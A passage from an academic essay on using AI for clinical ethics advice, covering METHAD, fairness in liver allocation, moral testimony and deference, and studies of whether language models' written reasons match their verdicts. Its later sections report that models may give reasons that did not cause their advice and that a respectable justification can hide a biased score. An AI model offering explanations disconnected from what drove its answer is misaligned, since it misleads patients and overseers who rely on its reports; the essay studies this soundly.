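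This defence suits moral verdicts less well than doses or diagnoses. METHAD's output is about whether to treat, the step for which Durán and Jongsma say reliability is not enough. Somebody could still argue that a program might prove reliable at moral judgement itself, but the indicators of reliability would be hard to apply. There are no experimental data on whether it was right to respect a refusal, and a history of success presupposes some way of recognising success, so the remaining indicator is agreement with experts.

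### Committee verdicts as the standard of accuracy

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues explain why agreement with experts is a weaker standard in ethics than in diagnosis. Developers have trained programs that find lung cancer in scans better than radiologists do. The training scans included early ones in which radiologists had missed a cancer that later tests confirmed, so the programs could learn from those mistakes. A program that learns only from ethics committees' verdicts has no such correction, so it learns any mistaken verdict as the right answer and can at best match the committees. It might still help when a patient needs a decision before a committee can meet.

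One remedy they suggest is to combine the verdicts of many committees, so that one committee's mistakes matter less. If five committees each reached the right answer in 80% of cases and their errors were independent, the majority would be right in 94%. But pooling doesn't help with errors that the committees share. If most of their members underestimate the quality of life of disabled people, the pooled verdicts will reflect the same error, and a larger majority will have supported them.

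They also worry that a trade-off that is right in an easy case may be wrong in a hard one, whereas the signs of cancer probably look much the same from one patient to the next. Most people would agree that an unconscious adult should have a painful emergency operation that will very probably save their life. It doesn't follow that a tiny chance of an acceptable life justified three months of painful intensive care for Charlie Gard.

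Demaree-Cotton and colleagues describe METHAD's training cases as rather obvious, whereas Hildt calls them complex. Both may be partly right. Clinicians found these cases difficult enough to seek advice, but a case is only useful for training if somebody has settled on an answer. Disputes that ended without an answer therefore tend to be left out of the training set, even though a committee would most want help with them.

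A more ambitious remedy is to train a program on a very large number of ordinary people's judgements about short, simple cases. The program might learn how people respond to intentions, harm, benefit, autonomy, fairness and personal relationships, and then combine these patterns in a long clinical case, which people find difficult because their attention moves from one aspect to another. I'm not convinced that this resolves the worry about hard cases, since the training cases would be even simpler than METHAD's. It would work only if hard cases involve the same considerations as simple ones, combined in the same way.

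The last remedy is collective reflective equilibrium, which starts from judgements gathered from the public but leaves them open to revision. Some judgements, such as those that change with the wording of the question, should be left out. The method avoids the mistake of treating the majority as right. It also brings back human reasoning, because when a common intuition conflicts with a principle, somebody has to decide which to give up.

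### The argument from fair procedure

Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, argue that people also have a claim to a fair process, which good results can't replace. Their example is the allocation of donated livers. Most countries have given priority to the patients most likely to die soon, whom doctors identify with a score based on three blood measurements. The United Kingdom uses a system with 28 variables, seven about the donor and 21 about the recipient, to direct each liver to the patient in whom it should last longest. People can still work out how much each variable counts. Neural networks may predict survival after a transplant more accurately, but they don't show how much each variable counts.

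Developers can leave out a patient's ethnicity, gender, occupation and place of residence, but a network may reconstruct them from combinations of clinical variables. Nobody could then tell how much these details affected the ranking, and a patient who may die without a liver has good reason to ask whether they did. Rueda and colleagues conclude that fair procedure demands explainability, because people need it to detect bias and hold somebody accountable.

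They don't rule out opaque systems. An opaque ranking matters less when there are three livers for three compatible patients than when somebody will go without. They also cite citizens' juries in which most jurors preferred accuracy to explainability for kidney transplants, though not in criminal justice. If nobody can explain the algorithm, the hospital should explain why it uses the algorithm and which ethical criteria guide the distribution. Babic and colleagues would give Tom a similar explanation.

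Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, reply that justifiability serves procedural fairness better than transparency does. They take procedural fairness to mean that relevantly similar cases receive the same treatment. A readable model can violate this, as the rule about red sports cars shows. But a justification for one patient's treatment also doesn't show that similar patients were treated the same way. A hospital could have a sound reason for giving one man a liver and a sound reason for refusing a second man who is like him in every relevant way, and only comparing the two cases would show the unfairness.

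### Can a good justification hide a bad influence?

Babic and colleagues concede that people can produce false justifications. They value the demand for reasons partly because it makes decision-makers say something that others can challenge. Such a demand protects patients best where the right answer is clear. The woman's refusal is a good reason to withhold blood, regardless of what lowered her score.

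Patients have less protection when the considerations are evenly balanced. Suppose a program advises on intensive care for frail patients who have a small chance of recovery, and it scores uninsured patients slightly lower. A doctor could defend either giving or withholding intensive care for any of these patients. The lower scores will lead doctors to withhold it from some uninsured patients, and each family will hear a respectable reason. Reviewing these reasons one at a time won't show that insurance status affected the decisions, just as an appeal court could uphold every opinion of the judge who favours the police.

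Families often care about the motivating reason for this kind of decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that disputes about ending treatment often arise from a lack of openness about whether doctors think the treatment is futile or are rationing it. If they are rationing it because the hospital needs the bed, the family can ask about a transfer, which would be pointless if the treatment can't work anywhere.

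Comparing many decisions can reveal bias that is not apparent from the justification for any single one. If the program recommends intensive care for 70 of 100 insured patients and only 40 of 100 similar uninsured patients, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With ten patients in each group, a gap of seven to four would be weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Checking verdicts on rare dilemmas this way may therefore take years. Buijsman reports that the philosopher Krishnan considers such outcome data sufficient to identify bias without any explanation of the model.

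Outcomes are often ambiguous, however. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The white patients may be sicker, or doctors may be missing the signs of illness in Black patients. To find out, the hospital would need independent assessments of how ill all the patients were.

Another of their examples shows that a respectable reason can easily fit a suspicious result. Tom is Black and 57th in a queue of 100 for kidneys. The first 50 patients are all white, in their fifties and in poor health, while the last 50 are all Black, in their twenties and healthy apart from needing a kidney. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how this order could be justified, except perhaps by a random process. A fair lottery would divide the patients this way about once in 10²⁹ draws, so the result would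 be overwhelming evidence that the hospital hadn't used one. But a "sickest first" rule would produce this division every time, and the hospital could give that rule as its reason even if the algorithm had sorted the patients by race.

The hospital could make this harder by committing to a criterion before it sees the ranking, and by disclosing any later change. It could also test the algorithm directly by changing one fact at a time. If Tom moves up when only his recorded race changes, race affected his place, whatever reason the hospital gave him. If he stays where he is, the algorithm may still be inferring his race from other data. LIME and SHAP could then help the hospital choose which fact to change next, such as his postcode if they show that it has an unexpectedly large weight.

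## The view that clinicians should not rely on machine moral verdicts

A program could pass every test for bias and still leave hospital staff unable to say why its advice is right. Jeffrey Byrnes and Michael Robinson think this is a strong reason to keep such programs out of clinical ethics. In *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (published online in 2024 and in print in 2025), they argue that staff who relied on a program could not justify their decisions to patients, colleagues or the people who oversee them, and could not resist the program when it was wrong. They leave the question open, but put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use these systems.

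### What the nurses could tell the family

Their main example is based on a case that one of them encountered as a hospital ethicist. A 17-year-old had been HIV positive and on antiretroviral drugs since birth. While in hospital for something minor, he became overwhelmed by the routine procedures and began refusing the drugs. He clearly understood his illness. The nurses were distressed that he might go without treatment, but they were also distressed at the thought of forcing it on him.

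The ethicist on call agreed that it is sometimes right to force a life-saving drug on a distressed patient, especially if one dose is enough. But this patient would have to be forced to take his drugs twice a day, indefinitely, and they could help him in the long term only if he cooperated. The nurses could then explain to his family what they thought they should do, and how his case differed from one in which force would be right.

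Suppose a program had advised the clinicians to stop the drugs. They could have inferred that the patient's autonomy outweighed the medical benefit, but not why. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to saying that a football team won because it scored more points. On their account, to say that an act is right is to say that the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it, so explaining why it is right requires explaining why the reasons for it are weightier.

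Opacity makes this problem worse, but readable models have it too. Byrnes and Robinson apply the objection to fuzzy cognitive maps such as METHAD and to learned rules such as MedEthEx's. They add that even the programmers could not work out why a program arrived at its weights. That is an overstatement, since METHAD's search kept whatever weights fitted the ethicists' answers. But this explanation gives no moral reason for the weights.

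A rule could do better than the football comparison suggests. A rule never to force a treatment that depends on the patient's lasting cooperation would give the nurses most of what the ethicist told them. But someone would first have to include cooperation as an input, and none of the questions METHAD's developers describe covers it.

Byrnes and Robinson also consider having a language model explain another program's verdict. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches Google for reasons why doctors prefer caesareans. The reasons he finds explain why some doctors would recommend one, but not why he did. They think the language model would be rationalising in the same way.

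Like other rationalisations, these explanations may still give good reasons. Reading that the 17-year-old would need force twice a day would have helped his nurses, whether or not the program had used that fact to reach its verdict.

### Advice that staff may ignore and advice they must follow

The second argument is a dilemma about authority. If staff are free to ignore the program, Byrnes and Robinson expect them to follow it only when they already agree, so there is little point in consulting it. If staff must follow it, nothing protects patients when it is wrong, perhaps because of a gap in the training cases or a mistyped answer. Once following the program is routine, people will seldom recognise its mistakes, which may become permanent. Ethicists could check the advice, but only by reviewing each case themselves, which would cancel the savings.

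The first half of the dilemma is too hasty. The nurses asked for advice because they were torn, and a fairly reliable answer can change a torn person's mind. Suppose a nurse is 80% sure that the 17-year-old should have his drugs, and a program that is right in 75% of cases advises against it. If its errors are equally common in both directions and unrelated to hers, her confidence should fall to 57%, which means she takes the advice seriously without being bound by it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends this approach for expert advice in general, treating an AI system's output as a contributory reason that people weigh with their other evidence, rather than as a replacement for their judgement.

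It is hard to know how much weight to give METHAD's verdict. METHAD agreed with ethicists in 75% of test cases overall, but in 92% of refusals and 81% of cases about consent in minors. The 17-year-old is a minor who refuses, so either of the last two rates could apply. The nurse's confidence would fall to 26% if she used the rate for refusals and to 48% if she used the rate for minors. These rates also measure agreement with ethicists, so at most they help her predict what an ethicist would advise.

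If the program's advice included a reason, such as the drugs' dependence on his cooperation, the nurse could consider that reason directly instead of guessing at the program's reliability. So the first half of the dilemma depends heavily on the advice coming without reasons. The second half would remain even if nurses could read every weight in the program. They might see clearly that the advice was wrong, but if hospital policy required them to follow it, they would still have to hold him down twice a day.

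In *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast interview with the philosopher, Pierson and Gibert asked whether bioethicists are moral experts. McGrath distinguished the authority of someone who knows more, such as a physicist, from that of someone who gets to decide, such as a legislator. Her main worry was that people slip from one to the other. For example, when a research review board gets the power to approve studies, people start to assume that it knows best. A hospital that made a program's verdicts binding would risk the same mistake, because the policy would give the program power over decisions without improving its advice.

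### Taking someone's word that an act is wrong

Even a nurse with good grounds for trusting a machine's moral verdict may lack something she needs. Philosophers discuss this problem as one of moral testimony. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls a moral claim given without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals", pure moral testimony. Taking a friend's word that animals can suffer seems fine, but it seems odder to take her word that eating them is wrong without asking why.

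McGrath gives the example of a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but tells people he is a vegetarian because his wife told him that eating it is immoral. This seems strange, but nobody would find it strange if he turned left because she has a better sense of direction. McGrath had already described this contrast as a puzzle in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there are moral facts, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to them should be no odder than deferring to a geographer.

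Hills answers that people can learn from testimony that an act is wrong without understanding why. She treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why doctors must not transfuse the woman who refuses blood can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can conclude that a transfusion would be wrong from the fact that she is competent and has refused, and they can supply that reason if they are told only the conclusion. They can also do both in similar cases. People acquire these abilities mostly through practice, so hearing the right answer is rarely enough to give them understanding.

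Suppose a nurse reads 0.13 on a screen and believes, correctly, that nobody should transfuse a bleeding woman who has refused blood. McGrath counts even a facial expression as a way of passing on a moral view, and 0.13 is about as informative as one. When the woman's husband asks why she isn't getting blood, the nurse can't tell him. Then a bleeding man arrives who also refuses, but he has a head injury and thinks the bag contains poison. If the nurse understood why the woman shouldn't be transfused, she would see that the reason doesn't apply to him. If she has only the number, she may treat the two refusals alike, or she may enter his details, get another number and be no better prepared for the third patient.

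Most nurses already know about informed refusal, so the lack of understanding matters more in cases they find hard.

Hills also argues that an act based on pure testimony lacks moral worth, even if it is right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him to has not acted for the reasons that make it right. This matters less in a hospital, because the woman wants the doctors to respect her refusal and has little reason to care whether the nurse deserves moral credit for it. Hills accepts that some people should defer, because their moral judgement is so poor that they would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told.

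### A defence of moral deference

Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) denies that taking someone's word on a moral question is specially wrong. People do it whenever they take moral advice. In one of her examples, a couple planning their wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the wealthier parents. The couple's own interests may bias them, and the friend may simply be better at judging fairness, as an experienced docter is better at reading X-rays. Thinking longer could make the couple's judgement worse, because it gives them time to rationalise what they want. A nurse who has grown fond of a patient might have the same reason to distrust her own reaction.

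McGrath argues that it is hard to find out whom to trust on moral questions. Anyone can check a weather app by going outside, but people can check a moral adviser only by using their own moral judgement. Sliwa replies that people have no independent check on their own judgement either, so the lack of one is no reason to prefer their own judgement to an adviser's. McGrath suggests that you have some evidence for trusting someone if you have often disagreed with them and later come round to their view. A hospital could record how often this happens with a program, but staff would have to think through each disputed case themselves, which is the work they wanted the program to save them.

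Sliwa's defence does not easily extend to a bare score. She accepts that testimony can't settle controversial questions, because a generally reliable adviser may not be reliable on them, and another adviser would have said the opposite. Hospitals are likely to want ethics advice on such questions. She also says that sensible people don't believe even a reliable adviser blindly. If a good doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, something has gone wrong, and asking "What makes you think so?" is an easy way to find out what. A nurse who accidentally entered the woman's capacity as absent instead of full can't find the error this way if the system gives only a score.

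Advice that includes reasons is different because it can help the hearer understand why an act is right or wrong. Sliwa points out that a friend can tell you an act is wrong because it is cruel, and that people learn physics largely from textbooks and lectures. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than purely deferential, meaning that the hearer's own knowledge plays a significant part in what she learns from it. The ethicist's remark to the nurses fits this description, since they already knew that the drugs had to be taken twice a day and the ethicist showed them why it mattered.

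A machine could in principle help a nurse understand a moral question without understanding it itself, just as a textbook can teach her physics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that successful answers to moral questions do not show that a language model has moral understanding, but the nurse is the one who needs to understand.

### Autonomy over value judgements

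Hildt objects more generally that automating moral decisions means giving up autonomy over value judgements. On this view, autonomy in moral decisions requires people to decide by their own preferences and values instead of receiving recommendations derived from AI.

A patient who asks her sister or her priest what to do receives a recommendation and still makes her own decision, so an objection to all recommendations would rule out too much. The objection is stronger when the recommendation contains a value judgement that the patient can't see. Suppose a program gives dialysis a low score, and an elderly man turns it down because his doctor tells him the program advises against it. The score depends partly on a judgement about how much discomfort an extra year is worth, and he might have judged that differently. METHAD would let him rank length of life against quality of life, but Hildt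 notes that such a tool tends to leave out hopes, worries and fears. For example, he may want the extra year because he is afraid of how his wife will manage alone.

Clinicians can lose autonomy too. Hildt expects doctors and even ethics committees to give the tool's judgement more authority than their own, because it represents a large body of earlier committee decisions. METHAD would not deserve that authority, because it learned from so few cases.

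Hildt also fears that such tools would standardise decisions that people now make in more varied ways, and perpetuate past positions. A hospital committee that is wrong about when a 15-year-old may refuse treatment affects only that hospital's patients, but a program that makes the same mistake gives wrong advice to every hospital that uses it. Some variation is hard to defend, though, such as treating two similar patients differently only because they live in different towns. Standardisation is harmful when the shared answer is wrong, or when reasonable people would answer differently.

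### Clinicians already defer to committees

One reply is that hospitals already take moral advice from ethicists and committees, and clinicians are free to ignore that advice too. If a program's advice is pointless because it is optional, then so is the advice of ethicists and committees.

Byrnes and Robinson see two differences between consulting an ethicist and consulting the program. First, an ethicist gives reasons, so a clinician who disagrees is under pressure to answer them, and the ethicist can then clear up a misunderstanding or add a point. Second, the program's verdict depends on what the clinician typed in, and she always knows more about the patient than that, so she always has an excuse to dismiss it. She can tell an ethicist the rest in conversation. Byrnes and Robinson call this "two-way education" and think it can end in a shared decision.

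The second difference is smaller than it looks, because committees also depend on what clinicians tell them. But a committee can ask for more information. If the nurse doesn't mention the brother of the woman who refuses blood, a committee member may ask who was in the room when she refused.

Committee members do not work everything out for themselves either. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that deliberating together can require limited moral deference, and that people who refuse to defer and trust themselves too much can derail the discussion. For example, a surgeon on the committee might accept a chaplain's view that a family is being treated disrespectfully, even though the surgeon cannot yet see the disrespect.

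The reply works well against committees that only issue conclusions. A nurse on the night shift who finds "ethics committee advises against transfusion" in the notes understands no more than one who reads a machine's output of 0.13, although she can phone a committee member in the morning and ask why.

Language models have narrowed the difference between consulting a machine and consulting a committee, since a nurse can question a model at any hour and it can ask her about the case. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes models as able to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives rather than from one stable standpoint. If the nurse objects to the advice, the model may switch to a different position instead of defending the original one. Committee members also change their minds, but their colleagues can remind them of what they argued before and ask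 what has changed.

The clearest remaining difference between a committee and a program is that committee members can answer for their advice. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills asks whether people who trust moral testimony can pass blame, or requests for justification, back to the speaker. With a committee they sometimes can. The husband could meet its chair, who might defend the advice, apologise for it or change how the committee works. A program's developers could answer for how they built it, and the hospital for buying it, but neither has considered whether this woman should receive blood. The hospital could appoint someone to answer for each verdict, but that person would need to understand every case and so would be doing most of an ethicist's job.

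Answerability also affects why people ask for advice. Sliwa describes a woman who consults her mother about every hard moral decision so that she can blame her mother afterwards. A program would serve this purpose even better, because it would never object to being blamed.

### A verdict as a prompt to think again

Another reply is that a verdict can start a discussion without settling it, much as a readable model might help a committee make its reasoning explicit. Suppose a team would reach the right answer in eight of 12 cases and a program in nine, and their errors are unrelated. On average, their verdicts would differ in five cases, and the team would be wrong in three of those. The team could therefore correct three of its four mistakes by reconsidering only these five cases. In the fourth, both would be wrong, and the program's agreement would make the team more confident. If the program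 had learned from ethicists who share the team's blind spots, more of the mistakes would be shared.

This is a good answer to the dilemma about authority, because the advice is useful although nobody has to follow it. But it works only if the team can judge a case better the second time. A large hospital could send the five disputed cases to its ethics committee. Byrnes and Robinson expect programs to appeal most to rural and underfunded hospitals, which can't easily afford ethicists. There, the same people would reconsider the case with the same knowledge. The reply also depends on staff thinking again, rather than giving in, when they disagree with a program, and only experiments can establish whether they do.

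### When there is no time to consult

The last reply concerns emergencies. If a doctor has minutes to decide about a bleeding patient, no committee can meet, and the alternative to the program is the doctor's own hurried judgement. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* mentions Markovits and Enoch, who argue that acting on moral advice can have moral worth when someone doesn't know what to do and has no better option. The program would then only have to be better than a hurried doctor, which is a lower standard than matching a committee.

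It is unclear whether METHAD would meet even this standard. Its developers compared it with ethicists' considered answers, not with quick decisions by doctors. Answering 20 questions at 15 seconds each would take five minutes, and in an emergency some answers would be guesses, because the doctor may not know whether the patient is thinking clearly or whether the card in her purse still reflects her wishes.

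For common emergencies, such as a patient refusing blood, a simpler solution is for a committee to write a page of guidance, with reasons, that doctors can read in advance. A program might help most in unusual emergencies, but its record on ordinary cases is least informative there.

Lack of time also excuses the doctor only from consulting anyone beforehand. The husband will still want an explanation the next day, and by then the committee can review the case with the doctor. If it finds that the score was wrong, it can tell the husband and warn the staff before the next patient arrives.

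## Whether a language model's stated reasons match its verdicts

Suppose the doctor treating the woman who refuses blood asks a language model what to do. It advises against the transfusion and adds a paragraph about her competence, her refusal and the respect that doctors owe her. The doctor could ask three questions about that paragraph:

- **Mention:** does it bring up the values at stake, including those that favour transfusing her?
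- **Fit:** do its reasons support the advice?
- **Cause:** did the facts it cites produce the advice?

A model's explanation can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, ChatGPT's answer about the woman who refused a caesarean covered all four principles but treated a danger to her and a danger to her baby as the same thing. A stated reason can also be consistent with the model's advice even if the model didn't use it to reach that advice.

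Which of the three questions matters depends on where people look for the justification. Those who look for it in an inspectable model care about cause, so a language model's paragraph would have to be as closely connected to its verdict as METHAD's map is to its score. Muralidharan and colleagues, who want reasons in words, mainly need mention and fit, because a patient can use a good reason even if the model did not use it. Babic and colleagues need none of the three to justify a decision, since people supply the justification, but knowing the cause would help them find a bias hidden behind a respectable reason. Byrnes and Robinson would call the paragraph a rationalisation unless it named the cause, and even then they would want someone who could explain why those reasons outweigh the others.

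### Inferring priorities from choices

The most detailed evidence on medical dilemmas comes from VALUEPRISM, an instrument introduced in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* It has 50 dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one dilemma, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The doctors can insert a new line and keep ventilating her, as her parents ask, or remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable. Physicians reviewed 110 draft cases and rejected 60, and two physicians reviewed each case that remained.

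The researchers put every case to 12 models ten times each, and once to each of 25 physicians in the United States. They then estimated how much each decision-maker prioritised the four principles, using only the choices. Every option has a tag for each principle: 1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's tag from the first's gives a difference, Δ, between −2 and 2. The method fits a logistic model to these differences:

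$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_A\Delta_A+w_B\Delta_B+w_N\Delta_N+w_J\Delta_J$$

Here *p* is the proportion of times the decision-maker chose the first option, and the four values of *w* are the weights for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. A second formula turns the weights into shares that add up to 1:

$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{w_v/0.262}}{\sum_u e^{w_u/0.262}}$$

The researchers chose the constant 0.262 because it best recovered the priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers whose true priorities they knew.

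In the case of the man with dementia who refuses antibiotics, suppose treating him promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, leaving him untreated does the reverse, and the other two principles play no part. Treating him then scores 2 higher on beneficence and 2 lower on autonomy than leaving him untreated. The log-odds of treating him are 2(*w*<sub>B</sub> − *w*<sub>A</sub>), which equals 2 × 0.262 × ln(π<sub>B</sub>/π<sub>A</sub>). In the physicians' pooled choices, beneficence has a share of 0.286 and autonomy 0.437, so the log-odds are −0.22, a 44% chance of treating him. GPT-5.2's shares are 0.676 and 0.061, so its log-odds are 1.26, a 78% chance.

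| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice | Predicted chance of treating the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 78% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 71% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 52% |
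| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 44% |

The first four models in the table were the outliers, with profiles further from the pooled physicians' profile than about 95% of individual physicians' profiles were. Gemini 3 Pro was the closest. All 12 models gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it less than 16.7%, the smallest share any physician gave it.

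The shares make these differences look larger than they are. GPT-5.2's share for beneficence is 11 times its share for autonomy, yet the formula predicts it would leave the man untreated more than one time in five. A low share for autonomy does not mean a model will usually override a refusal. Sonar Pro's share for autonomy is less than half of Gemini's, but the two have almost the same predicted chance of treating him, because Sonar Pro's share for beneficence is also low.

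The profiles also change between versions. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its share for autonomy was 12.0%, about twice GPT-5.2's, and its distance from the physicians was just inside the normal range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases.

### Steady choices and balanced texts

In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the physicians' votes. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and its answers were no more varied in the cases that divided the physicians. A family that asks one model about the premature baby would probably get the same advice every time, with no sign that doctors disagree.

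This steadiness also limits what the value profiles can explain. A decision-maker with a 78% chance of treating the man would give nine or more identical answers out of ten only about a third of the time. GPT-5.2 was that consistent in 80% of the cases, so something other than the four weights must determine many of its answers, perhaps clinical details that the tags leave out. The profile summarises a tendency across 50 cases, so it cannot show which value decided a particular patient's case.

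The researchers also gave the models' written responses a coverage score, which measures how fully a response mentions the values on both sides. For example, when deciding whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will, beneficence and non-maleficence favour holding him, while autonomy and justice favour discharging him. A response that mentions every value except justice covers all of one side and half of the other, so it scores 0.75. The models averaged 0.86, a good score for mentioning the relevant values.

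The average fell to 0.61 when the researchers scored emphasis, which takes into account how many of a response's sentences discuss each value. They suggest that models may write more about the side they end up choosing. That is plausible, but the score cannot confirm it, because it would be the same if the extra words went to the other side. Any text that argues for a conclusion would also normally give more attention to the side it favors.

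The coverage figure may be somewhat too high. A language model labelled the sentences, and two reviewers each accepted about 86% of its labels. In some of the rejected cases, the model had counted a routine follow-up plan or a passing reference to dignity as a discussion of one of the principles. The reviewers did not look for values the model had missed, and any it missed would have lowered the figure.

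Neither score measures whether the stated reasons caused the verdict, but a further experiment with three models came closer. Rewording the sentences that carried the values changed the answer in fewer than 9% of trials, compared with 3% when the researchers ran the same text again. Reversing a sentence's meaning, for instance so that the patient now wanted the other treatment, changed the answer in 23%, so the facts about values did affect the verdicts. In the other 77% the answer stayed the same, which may be reasonable if other values still supported it. But if a model had written that the patient's wish was decisive, reversing the wish should have reversed its advice. Researchers could test this by comparing each explanation with whether the answer changed after the reversal.

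### How 38 tags changed the rankings

VALUEPRISM's biggest weakness is that its profiles depend on the tags. Eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time on average. They disagreed mostly about whether an option affected a principle at all. For example, one physician might say that keeping the baby on a ventilator violates justice because intensive care is scarce, while another might consider justice irrelevant.

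The researchers then replaced a tag whenever most of the new annotators had chosen a different one. Only 38 of the 400 tags changed, but the highest-ranked value changed for six of the 12 models, and only two models kept the same order of all four values. The models' distances from the physicians changed less, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest away. The study is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-5.2 chooses differently from these physicians than that it ranks beneficence first.

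The physicians' answers are also a rough standard. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and each answered each case once. A different statistical method raised their share for autonomy from 43.7% to 55.8%. GPT-5.2, one of the tested models, drafted the cases and their first tags, although physicians edited many of them.

The two-option format also leaves out compromises, which are part of ethical advice. VALUEPRISM deliberately excludes compromises such as asking the man with dementia again later, because its method requires a choice between fixed options.

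### Blaming a smoker and giving him an equal chance

A model can appear to contradict itself when it doesn't. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models scenarios adapted from a study of human participants. In the scenarios, two patients need the same kidney and are alike except that Patient B smoked, drank heavily, abused drugs or ate badly. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

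People and models rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, at averages of 4.42 and 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they disagreed about who should get the kidney. In a second set of scenarios, where Patient B had given up the habit and had the same prospects as Patient A, about 68% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, while the models chose to decide at random in 83% of their answers.

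This would be a mismatch only if blame for smoking had to reduce a person's claim to treatment, and many people deny that it does. A paramedic can think a drunk driver is entirely responsible for a crash and still treat him first because he is bleeding the most. In the kidney scenarios, the two patients have equal need and prospects, so someone who thinks past behaviour shouldn't count has a good reason to draw lots.

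The models' other answers support this reading. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating for the statement that deciding on the basis of Patient B's behaviour would be unfair was 5.6, compared with 3.9 for people. Their answers would have been contradictory if they had rated smokers as deserving lower priority but still chosen to draw lots. Hosseini and colleagues also conclude that the models' answers are consistent and reflect a different view of fairness from that of most participants. The participants' choice is also coherent if people should bear the consequences of the risks they take, so the disagreement is about justice, the principle that METHAD leaves out.

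The models did not follow this position consistently. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%. GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to Patient B in about a fifth of its answers, which neither equal treatment nor personal responsibility would support. Some models were also less likely to favour Patient A when Patient B could not have known the risks. That makes sense if responsibility matters, but someone who thinks it should never affect who gets a kidney would draw lots whether or not Patient B could have known.

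To see how the models connected blame and allocation, the researchers collected 450 further answers with written reasoning from five configurations. In 279 of them, the model rated Patient B as highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of those, the text described him as responsible and then gave fairness as the reason to set that aside.

This is good evidence that the stated reasons fit the verdicts, but Hosseini and colleagues also make a claim about cause when they call the random choice a "deliberate refusal" to let responsibility decide. Training that discourages discrimination might produce both the random choice and the paragraph about fairness, without the paragraph influencing the choice. The researchers reply that models also rate the alternative as unfair and randomise slightly more often when they reason at length. But the ratings are further outputs of the same training,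 and the effect of longer reasoning does not show which part of it mattered. The count of reasons is also rough, because a keyword search did most of the sorting, and the researchers warn that words about fairness come almost automatically with an option to decide randomly. For the two GPT models, they could read only an explanation written for the user, because OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning.

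### Lofty reasons for ordinary choices

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches between 13 models' justifications and their choices. They collected more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas, including whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. They classified the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Reasoning at Stage 1 is about avoiding punishment, at Stage 4 about following society's rules, and at Stages 5 and 6 about rights and universal principles.

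The models' answers were at Stage 5 or 6 in 86% of cases. Kasat and colleagues put the figure for people at about 20%, with Stage 4 the most common. Justifications and choices usually went together, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that seemed to fit Stage 3 or 4. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling.

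When a model's stated reason and its choice seem to belong to different Kohlberg stages, the mismatch is hard to interpret because the stages describe reasons rather than acts. An outright contradiction is much easier to recognize, such as arguing that a patient's right to know outweighs everything else and then advising his doctor to lie. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. He might steal it because he would be lonely without her or because a life matters more than property, and those reasons belong to different stages. Similarly, a doctor might tell a patient the truth because the hospital requires it or because the patient has a right to know. A choice that resembles Stage 4 can therefore follow from a Stage 6 reason.

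Using models as judges adds uncertainty. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 classified the answers, and their average stages differed by no more than 0.12, but this does not show that they put the same answers in the same stages. The judges were also least confident about Stages 3 and 4, which they must recognise to find decoupling. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may respond to elevated language, that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what training rewards, and that people should check the classifications.

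The high scores therefore show mainly that models write about rights and principles. The evidence that their justifications are decoupled from their choices is suggestive but weak. A better test would show people only a model's justification and ask them to guess its choice. If they guessed wrong more often for Llama 4 Scout than for DeepSeek R1, which had one of the smallest gaps, the finding would no longer depend on Kohlberg's theory or on other models' judgement.

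### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

To test what caused an answer, researchers add a detail to the question that should not matter, compare the answers with and without it, and check whether the explanation mentions it. If the detail changes the answer, an explanation that leaves it out is missing a cause. LIME and SHAP also change inputs, but they don't examine the model's own written explanations.

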